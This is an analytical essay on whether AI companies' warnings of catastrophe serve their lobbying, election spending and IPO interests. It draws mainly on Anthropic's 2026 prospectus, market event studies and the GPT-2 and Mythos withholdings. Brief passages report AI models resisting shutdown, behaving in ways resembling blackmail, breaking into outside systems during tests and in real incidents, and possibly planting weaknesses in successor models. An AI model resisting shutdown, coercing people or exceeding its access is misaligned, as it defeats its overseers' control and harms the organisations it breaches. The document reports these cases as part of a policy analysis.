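American states were the first to turn the warnings into bills. California's SB 1047 was the clearest test of the theory that big developers want rules their rivals cannot afford. It covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and could have been sued if it caused a catastrophe. Hardly any small company could have fallen under the bill. If the theory were right, big developers should have welcomed it, or at least tolerated it.

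OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove parts of it, including much of the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened. After they amended the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September.

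Its successor, SB 53, required much less. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Anthropic, which already published such a plan, endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

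| Measure | Companies in favour | Companies against, or seeking to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024): safety plans and liability for the costliest models | Musk, who owned xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| California SB 53 (2025): published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead; Meta set up a fund to back state candidates who favour light rules |
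| New York RAISE Act (2025): similar duties, with faster incident reports | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised an earlier version as too broad |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep it | Anthropic |

The last row concerns federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of burdensome state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Amodei argued against the ten-year ban on state AI laws in the New York Times that June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

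OpenAI has mostly sought less regulation, so its record fits badly with the charge that it uses fear to get itself regulated. The charge fits Anthropic better, since it supported SB 53, a law it could comply with cheaply. But OpenAI and Google had already published safety plans too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals. Anthropic also opposed federal pre-emption, which would have spared it the expense of complying with many different state laws.

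The history of the technology industry gives weak support to the wider capture theory, that firms lobby for rules to keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have been remarkably unlikely to seek such rules, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. The paper argues against central regulation of AI, and warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professions threatened by AI would also try to capture a regulator.

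#### What policy experts expect capture to look like

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted semi-structured interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. They wanted to know what would count as capture of the rules for general-purpose AI and how companies were pursuing it.

The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, as a way industry captures policy. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned the prestige that makes officials defer to industry people.

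Warnings of catastrophe could work through several of these channels. A chief executive who warns senators about extinction helps choose the subject of the hearing, which may leave less time for other subjects, such as copyright. That would be capture towards a misplaced emphasis, and it could happen without a licensing scheme. The counts record how many experts raised each channel. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the 17 experts were chosen for their expertise and aren't a representative sample.

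### David Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared AI to a mysterious creature and said that some fear of it was appropriate. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

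Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei published a longer answer. He wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempted any company with less than $500 million in revenue. He also wrote that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that it had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

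The exemption is a good reply to the claim that SB 53 burdens start-ups. But Sacks was making a larger claim about the effect of fear on all fifty state legislatures. Some of them have passed laws on hiring software or chatbots that do apply to small firms. To support his claim, he would have needed to show that Anthropic caused those laws, but legislators had their own reasons for them, such as worries about discrimination and child safety. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also had interests of his own. He kept stakes in technology companies while in office, under federal ethics waivers, and denied that this was a conflict.

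### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donations are harder to fake than stated opinions. In the United States, super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates without giving them money directly, can accept unlimited donations but must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. By the end of September 2026, AI companies and their executives had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes donations on both sides of the argument.

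The larger donors wanted lighter rules. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants one set of light national rules that would override state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, about half of that sum. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

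Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, appeared some months later. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The condition does not stop the non-profit from spending other donors' money on campaigns, and a large gift for one purpose can free funds for another.

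Leading the Future and groups favouring stronger AI safeguards spent similar amounts on the US congressional elections. Leading the Future's committees had spent about $26 million in primaries and $8 million in the general election, while the groups favouring safeguards had spent $32.1 million and $6.9 million, according to CNBC's count from filings up to 20 October, cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. After the vote, Public First put its own total at more than $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

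More than two fifths of the money the two networks spent in the primaries went to the race for one seat in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent about $8 million to stop him, and a committee on the other side spent about $15 million to help him. He lost, 35% to 39%. OpenAI had welcomed the final version of his law six months earlier, but its president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest named donor to Leading the Future. Brockman gave as an individual, but he dropped a second gift of $25 million because OpenAI's staff objected so strongly.

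It is hard to tell what most of the networks' spending achieved. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, but many ran in safe districts and had hardly any record on AI. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Some winners did not always side with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

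The campaign also brought evidence that frightening the public hurts AI companies. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems whose makers "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Nobody can say how much of that mood came from talk of extinction, because electricity bills and data centres also had much to do with it. Still, Leading the Future went from promising $140 million to spending cautiously in safe seats, and only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had reached contested general election races by late October.

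### The pacing essays

During 2026, Amodei asked governments for more as his warnings grew. In January he thought they should start with transparency legislation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June he wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared legislators to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

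In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down and acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a remark his critics could use. If every leading company slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. The company in front has good reason to favor such a rule, and so does a company that fears its rivals would cut corners if it slowed alone.

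His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law for leading developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives its main parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new leading model or using one internally, without waiting for its release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
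- Every leading company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do in September.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators would stop models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for those levels.

The evidence is mixed on whether the plan would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Small firms would be exempt, so it could not shut them out. The waiting period would most affect whichever company relies most on AI to build AI, and by September Claude was reportedly writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code. Amodei also rejected two protections that a company would normally want in exchange for its support. He wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law, and that obeying federal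 law should not protect a company from lawsuits. However, the demands would have little effect on Anthropic unless Congress acted on them, which would take 60 votes in the Senate.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and lawsuits but doubted that the tests and audits would be effective. He noted that Anthropic had written one safety document to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it treated as the real one. He also thought that the promise to let evaluators see what employees see had been weakened because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

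#### Six weeks' delay

At the same time, Anthropic chose on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into making models more capable. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

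The six weeks Anthropic gave up on one training run are evidence of whether the company means what it says. The two to three days the world gained are more relevant to whether the delay matters for safety. A company could give up something real and still make almost no difference, because its smaller-scale research continues and its rivals keep working.

It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus in October. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that the products on sale that quarter arrived on schedule.

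Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to study its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic would hardly have chosen to publicise that number if it only wanted to look cautious, but it might have been glad of it if it was looking for investors.

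Amodei may also have been writing for his own staff. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Joe Benton, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic about two weeks before Coxon, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Brockman's abandoned donation shows that employees can change what executives do. When skilled staff are scarce and worried, a chief executive has a business reason to share their worry in public, even if customers ignore it.

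### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the group's one-sentence statement on extinction risk three years earlier. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", of quietly weakening its safety promises, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation.

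The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, and Nate Soares think AI may kill everyone, while Steven Pinker and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon are known for thinking such fears exaggerated. People who think the danger is real can therefore also believe that a company profits from talking about it.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made the most specific version of the charge. He told The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI and boast of it to investors as a "competitive advantage". Anthropic's own publications support both parts of this claim. Its listing documents described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The two statements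 don't contradict each other, since a technique can be both profitable and dangerous, but Anthropic chose a different emphasis for each audience.

The accusation about safety promises is accurate on its central fact. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Center's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York is harder to judge. Anthropic asked for a weaker version of California's SB 1047, and Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, but Anthropic then gave the amended SB 1047 qualified support when its largest rivals gave none.

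Some signatories gain if Anthropic's reputation falls. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. The Center for AI Safety also competes for donors with other safety groups. Its *AISN #86* argues that Anthropic's leadership is roughly the sole funder of AI safety organisations, which discourages them from criticising the company, and reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If that is right, some safety groups' silence about Anthropic deserves the same suspicion as the company's warnings.

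### What the paper trail leaves out

Most of the evidence on lobbying does not show motive. American lobbying reports list how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but they need not include which side it took. Super PACs must name their donors, but non-profits such as Build American AI, Leading the Future's issue-advertising arm, need not. Letters to governors are written for publication, so they may not reveal a company's private reasons.

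Even with a complete record, the same act could have several explanations. Anthropic could have endorsed SB 53 because it feared catastrophe, because the law cost it nothing, or because endorsement pleased its staff, and its letter would have read the same in each case. Conduct reveals more when different motives would lead to different actions. Anthropic supported exempting small firms, which a company that cared only about shielding itself from competitors would not do. It also asked legislators to limit the state's power to sue before harm occurs, which a company that cared only about catastrophe would not do.

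Internal documents can reveal more. The papers from Brussels showed what OpenAI had asked for privately, and Metz's account of the 2014 meeting included a reason as well as a position. More may come from a lawsuit that four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, their lawyers can ask for the emails in which executives discussed what to say about catastrophe, and why.

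## Prospectuses and share prices

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the risks it faces, and buyers can sue if the description is false or leaves out something important. Anthropic published its description on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Three and a half weeks later, investors paid $81.3 billion for the shares. People who think that warnings raise a developer's value could now cite that sum as evidence, although the buyers had many other reasons to invest.

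### What Anthropic told its investors

Every US prospectus has a section of risk factors, in which the company must list what could hurt investors. Anthropic's filled 93 of 335 pages, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, about half Anthropic's share. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words, so a company can write a long risk section without expecting a catastrophe.

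In the sentence that made the headlines, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people built and ran it without proper safeguards, especially if someone misused it, weaponized it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* reported that Anthropic attributed the worry to policymakers, regulators, researchers and people inside the company.

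Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had tried to resist shutdown and had behaved in ways "resembling blackmail", and that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*, picked out a warning that because Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety work, a faulty Claude could plant weaknesses in later models. A sceptic could read passages like these as boasts, since a model has to be capable to get round its makers' tests.

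Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and thought Anthropic had played down the danger. He noted that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as a routine technical problem. He believed the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Mills, who had called the same risk factors the wildest in IPO history, was comparing Anthropic with other companies going public, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. A sentence about what AI "could" do if mishandled does look mild next to Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

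### Why the lawyers put it in

Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the company misstated a material fact or left out one it had to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

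Suppose an Anthropic model caused a disaster that the company had not mentioned in its prospectus, and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $40. Buyers could claim up to $43 a share, or about $42 billion on 980 million shares, unless Anthropic could show that something else had caused part of the fall. Adding a paragraph to the risk factors takes a lawyer a few hours, so lawyers tend to list everything. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

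Anthropic's lawyers had less choice than most about disclosing AI risks. Any future plaintiff could quote Hubinger's estimate. Courts have also found it misleading to describe a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened, so the company had a strong reason to report the four break-ins. Before the prospectus came out, a writer at The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would present the risk of extinction as risks of regulation, lost reputation and liability. They mostly did. Anthropic wrote that inadequate safety measures could bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", all of which would cost shareholders money but fall short of extinction.

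The risk factors are weak evidence that Anthropic sells by frightening people or that its own fear is sincere, because a company that disliked discussing AI risk would have had to include much of the same text.

In the video for Anthropic's roadshow, the tour on which executives pitch the shares to large investors, Amodei said that AI done right could bring "an age of miracles" but that the company must manage the risks carefully. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". An investor could easily take this as a reason to choose Anthropic over a careless rival. Anthropic wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Wang and Soni of Reuters, who had seen an earlier draft, found that the company also called the returns on its safety spending unclear. It did not disclose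 how much it spends on safety, but said separately that safety work had used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July.

The prospectus also lists ways the company's stance on safety could lose it money. Anthropic told investors to expect "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. In February 2026 President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The refusal caused the dispute more than any forecast of catastrophe did, but a company that only wanted to look responsible could have done so at lower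 cost.

### The November sale

Anthropic first offered about 925 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it sold 980 million at $83. Technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Orders for the public sale came to about six times the number of shares available, as a PitchBook analyst told The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The following week the price fell back to where it had started:

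| Moment | Price per share | Change from the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| Close, 25 November | $82.79 | −0.3% |

Anthropic's 17% rise on its first day of trading was ordinary. By Ritter's long-running count, American IPOs since 1980 have gained just under 20% on average on their first day, because banks usually set the offer price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares. The stock market fell the day Anthropic listed, which makes its rise a little more impressive. But anyone who bought at the first trade and sold six days later lost about a quarter of their money.

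The founders' wealth depended heavily on the share price. Each of the seven held roughly 240 million shares, a little under 4% of the main class, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each sold 3,378,378 of them. No other existing owners sold shares. The founders received about $1.96 billion before costs for only 1.4% of their holdings. Amodei kept about 237 million shares, so every dollar added to the share price adds $237 million to his fortune. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If Amodei keeps his promise, each dollar is still worth about $47 million to him.

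That is a very large conflict of interest, and he would have it even if he had never mentioned catastrophe. Amazon has one too. It expected to own about 14.7% of Anthropic after the sale, a stake worth about $185 billion at the first day's close, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, had played down the danger. Nvidia also invested, despite Jensen Huang's complaint about doom stories.

#### What the price can't show

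No company has the same products as Anthropic and a more optimistic chief executive, so no direct comparison can show how much the warnings were worth. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and growth like that would attract buyers whatever its founders said about the future. SpaceX, with a much shorter list of risks, raised $86 billion in June, though it sells rocket launches as well as AI.

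The warnings were also not new by November. Amodei had been talking about large-scale destruction since at least 2023, and share prices move when investors learn something new. Even if his reputation had raised the company's value, it would have done so gradually, and the effect would be hard to separate from those of new models and funding rounds.

The orders also do not show that investors thought the warnings were false. Mowshowitz made this point while comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds. The company might kill everyone, he wrote, but in that case the two would perform identically. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance of extinction next year, and that if humanity survives, the share will be worth $120 and the bond $108. That risk cuts the expected value of both by a tenth, to $108 and $97.20, so the share is still worth about 11% more than the bond. The investor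 might save less, but has no reason to avoid Anthropic in particular.

In a catastrophe that left courts and stock exchanges working, Anthropic could lose its business while other companies carried on. Anthropic warned that a disaster might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, and investors who took that seriously should have offered less for the shares. A single warning can raise the share price by making the models sound powerful and lower it by making a lawsuit or a ban seem likelier. The price reflects only the net effect, combined with everything else that influences it.

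### How an event study works

Economists who want to know what one piece of news did to a share price use an event study. They compare the share's return with the return that the wider market would predict, and call the difference the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α (alpha) is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The work goes in four steps:

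1. Pick the moment when investors first learned the news, and a short window around it, often one to three days.
2. Estimate α and β from an earlier period, commonly the 120 to 250 trading days before the window.
3. Put the market's return during the window into the formula and subtract the answer from what the share really did.
4. Compare the abnormal return with the size of the share's ordinary unexplained movements. A share that often strays 3% from its prediction hasn't shown much by straying 3% on the day of a warning.

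Researchers normally average the result over many companies or many events, so that accidents cancel out.

The second step can't be done for Anthropic's debut, because the shares had no trading history from which to estimate β. Security companies are a better subject because they have been on the stock market for years. If the theory is right, they should also gain from warnings about AI-run hacking, because they sell protection.

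Mike Privette, who writes a newsletter on the cybersecurity business, tracks a basket of 13 cybersecurity shares. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, reports that the basket lost 19.8% between 2 January and the end of March 2026, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 4.8%. The simplest version of the formula sets α to 0 and β to 1, which gives an abnormal return of −19.8 − (−4.8) = −15.0 percentage points. If cybersecurity shares normally move 1.3% for each 1% move in the market, the market's fall predicts a loss of 6.2%, and the abnormal return is −13.6 points.

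Either figure is large, but three months is far too long a window to isolate the effect of a warning, because company results, changes in interest rates and many other events also move share prices in that time. An event study needs to measure the price change on the day of the warning.

### Security shares in 2026

The best-defined event came in late March, when a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company later gave it only to selected organisations. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Tenable and Okta all fell. A fund covering the whole sector lost about 3%, according to RTTNews (2026).

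How much of that 3% fall was due to the leak depends on how the rest of the market moved that day. If the market fell 1% and the fund's β was 1.3, the abnormal return would be −1.7%. If the fund's unexplained daily movements had a standard deviation of 1.2%, chance alone would produce a gap that big, up or down, on roughly one day in six. Several of the individual companies fell much further than the fund, so chance is a poor explanation for their falls. But they fell together and for one reason, so the six falls are not independent pieces of evidence.

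The shares dropped again in April after Anthropic officially announced Mythos. Privette writes that the sector lost close to $30 billion in value, and his basket reached a low 25.6% below its January starting point.

These falls don't fit the expectation that frightening news about hackers enriches the companies that stop them. Investors in March and April seem to have feared instead that an AI able to find and fix flaws would replace the products security companies sell. RTTNews reported two worries: that AI would make attacks more sophisticated, which should raise demand for protection, and that customers would need fewer conventional tools, which should reduce it. An event study can measure only their combined effect.

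Then the shares turned round. The returns in the table all run from 2 January:

| Date in 2026 | Privette's 13 security shares | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | −19.8% | −4.8% |
| End of September | +74.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 November | +64.4% | +10.0% |

Someone who bought the basket at the end of March had doubled their money by 2 November, while the S&P 500 gained about 16%. Privette argues that investors had misread the announcement. Finding a flaw is now the easy part, he says, but a large organisation still has to approve the repair, install it and check that it worked. In his account, demand for security rose because AI companies kept finding more flaws and AI kept writing more software that needed securing. Privette has an interest in the story, since his newsletter covers this industry and sells sponsorship. But he cautions that the AI announcements marked on his charts show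 timing and do not prove causation.

#### Other explanations for the rebound

Actual attacks are the most obvious alternative to warnings as an explanation for security spending. Between April and November OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an OpenAI model got into an Australian health database. A hospital that bought new security software in September may have been responding to events like these, and in that case would have bought it even without published warnings of catastrophe. The effects of attacks and warnings are hard to separate because the people giving the warnings cite the incidents, and journalists covering the incidents quote those people.

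The basket is also small, and two of its thirteen companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, contributed 47.4 percentage points of the gain. The other eleven together contributed about 17. Some of this imbalance comes from how Privette built the basket. He starts with the same number of shares in each company, so a company with expensive shares counts for more. If one share costs $400 and another costs $20, a 10% rise in the first raises their combined value by 9.5%, while a 10% rise in the second raises it by 0.5%. A basket with equal sums of money in each company could have given a rather different result.

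Takeovers also make share prices harder to interpret. A bid usually raises the target's share price overnight, and the buyer's moves with investors' opinion of the deal. Palo Alto agreed in July 2025 to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, another security company, so Palo Alto's share price in 2026 partly reflected how well investors thought the purchase was going.

Callum Williams, an economics journalist, doubted that there was anything unusual to explain. In a September post, which the economist Tyler Cowen reproduced in *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices* (Cowen, 2026), he wrote that cybersecurity shares had moved much more when they rose between 2020 and 2022 and fell between 2022 and 2023. Nobody had read extinction risk into those swings. This is a good answer to anyone who treats one volatile month in cybersecurity shares as evidence of how investors judge AI danger. It is a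 weaker answer to the narrower claim that particular warnings moved particular prices, because a volatile sector can still react to news, and detecting a reaction would require looking at prices over a short window. Cowen called the post "hardly the final word" and said that he was more pessimistic than the numbers.

Investors who owned security shares for the whole year did very well. Those who sold in April, when the warnings about Mythos were loudest, lost money because they believed AI would change the industry but guessed wrong about whether it would help or hurt security companies.

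### Investors who publish forecasts

Some people who publish forecasts about AI also manage investments that depend on those forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest case. He worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to control AI more capable than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said that the document in question was harmless and that his complaints about weak security had counted against him.

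That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, that companies would spend a trillion dollars on a single computing cluster, and that nobody yet knew how to control the superintelligence that would follow. He also started an investment fund with the same name. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, were among its first backers. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, when the S&P 500 gained about 6%.

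The essays helped to bring in the fund's money, so he has clearly profited from his forecasts. The fund invested in chip, power and data-centre companies, which earn more if developers build as much as he predicted, and made smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. It doesn't bet on his warning that a superintelligence could escape control, since no share would pay out if that happened. If governments acted on that warning and capped the training of large models, his holdings would probably fall in value.

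Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build power stations and computing clusters quickly and to guard its laboratories against Chinese spies. He did not ask for a pause. The construction would suit a fund that owns power and data-centre shares, but someone who sincerely feared losing a race to China would give the same advice and buy the same shares.

Outsiders can check part of this. American law requires managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares to report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. In 2025 the fund's reports included Intel, the cloud company CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Core Scientific, which is roughly what a reader of the essays would expect. The reports leave out stakes in private companies, and bets that a share will fall unless the manager makes those bets with options. They also list only the positions held on the last day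 of the quarter, so outsiders can't tell from them whether a manager bought shortly before publishing something and sold soon after.

In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against Capital Gains Research Bureau, an advisory firm that bought shares, recommended them to its subscribers and sold when the price rose, without telling subscribers about its trades. The advice may have been honest, but the firm broke the law by hiding a conflict of interest that subscribers would have wanted to consider. Aschenbrenner's interest is hardly hidden, because he named his fund after his essays.

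Aschenbrenner's investment of his own savings is fair evidence that he believes his forecast, because he loses money if it is wrong. Investing through a fund is weaker evidence, because most of the money belongs to other people and the manager typically takes a share of the gains without paying back any losses.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is an early investor in Anthropic and also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause training. His shares are worth more if people think Anthropic's models are powerful, but they would have been worth less, at least for a while, if Anthropic and the other laboratories had paused.

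## Two AI models held back as too dangerous

OpenAI, with GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, each announced a new model and said that most people could not have it because it was dangerous. Critics of AI warnings often cite both cases, since customers cannot test a model that is not for sale. Some of the same people were involved each time. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark were among the seven people who wrote OpenAI's announcement, two years before they helped to found Anthropic.

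| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger the developer described | Cheap fake news, impersonation and spam | Cyberattacks on software that banks, hospitals and power grids rely on |
| Who could use the full model at first | OpenAI's own staff | About 50 organisations |
| Sales given up | None, because OpenAI sold nothing | Sales to all other customers |
| Time until the public could use it | Almost nine months | Two months, for a similar model with safeguards |

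### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, so it could continue any passage that a user began. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

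OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released a research paper and a version with about 8% as many parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that other researchers could build a copy, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The words "too dangerous" do not appear in the post. The Guardian used them in a headline that day, and people kept repeating them.

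Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. The essay conceded that people had lived with Photoshop for years, but argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that the public had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

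OpenAI gained a great deal of attention, and it used the post to invite people interested in the policy questions to apply for jobs. A month later it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Nobody can say how much the warning contributed, because the model also interested investors by suggesting that larger models trained on more text would keep improving. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers, who expected an organisation with that name to publish its work. Because it lost no revenue, the delay was weak evidence that it believed its own warning.

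#### What OpenAI found when it looked for misuse

In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It published a model about a quarter of the full size and gave larger versions to selected partners to study. A version about half the full size followed in August, with a report on what the company had learned. MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI considered both staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

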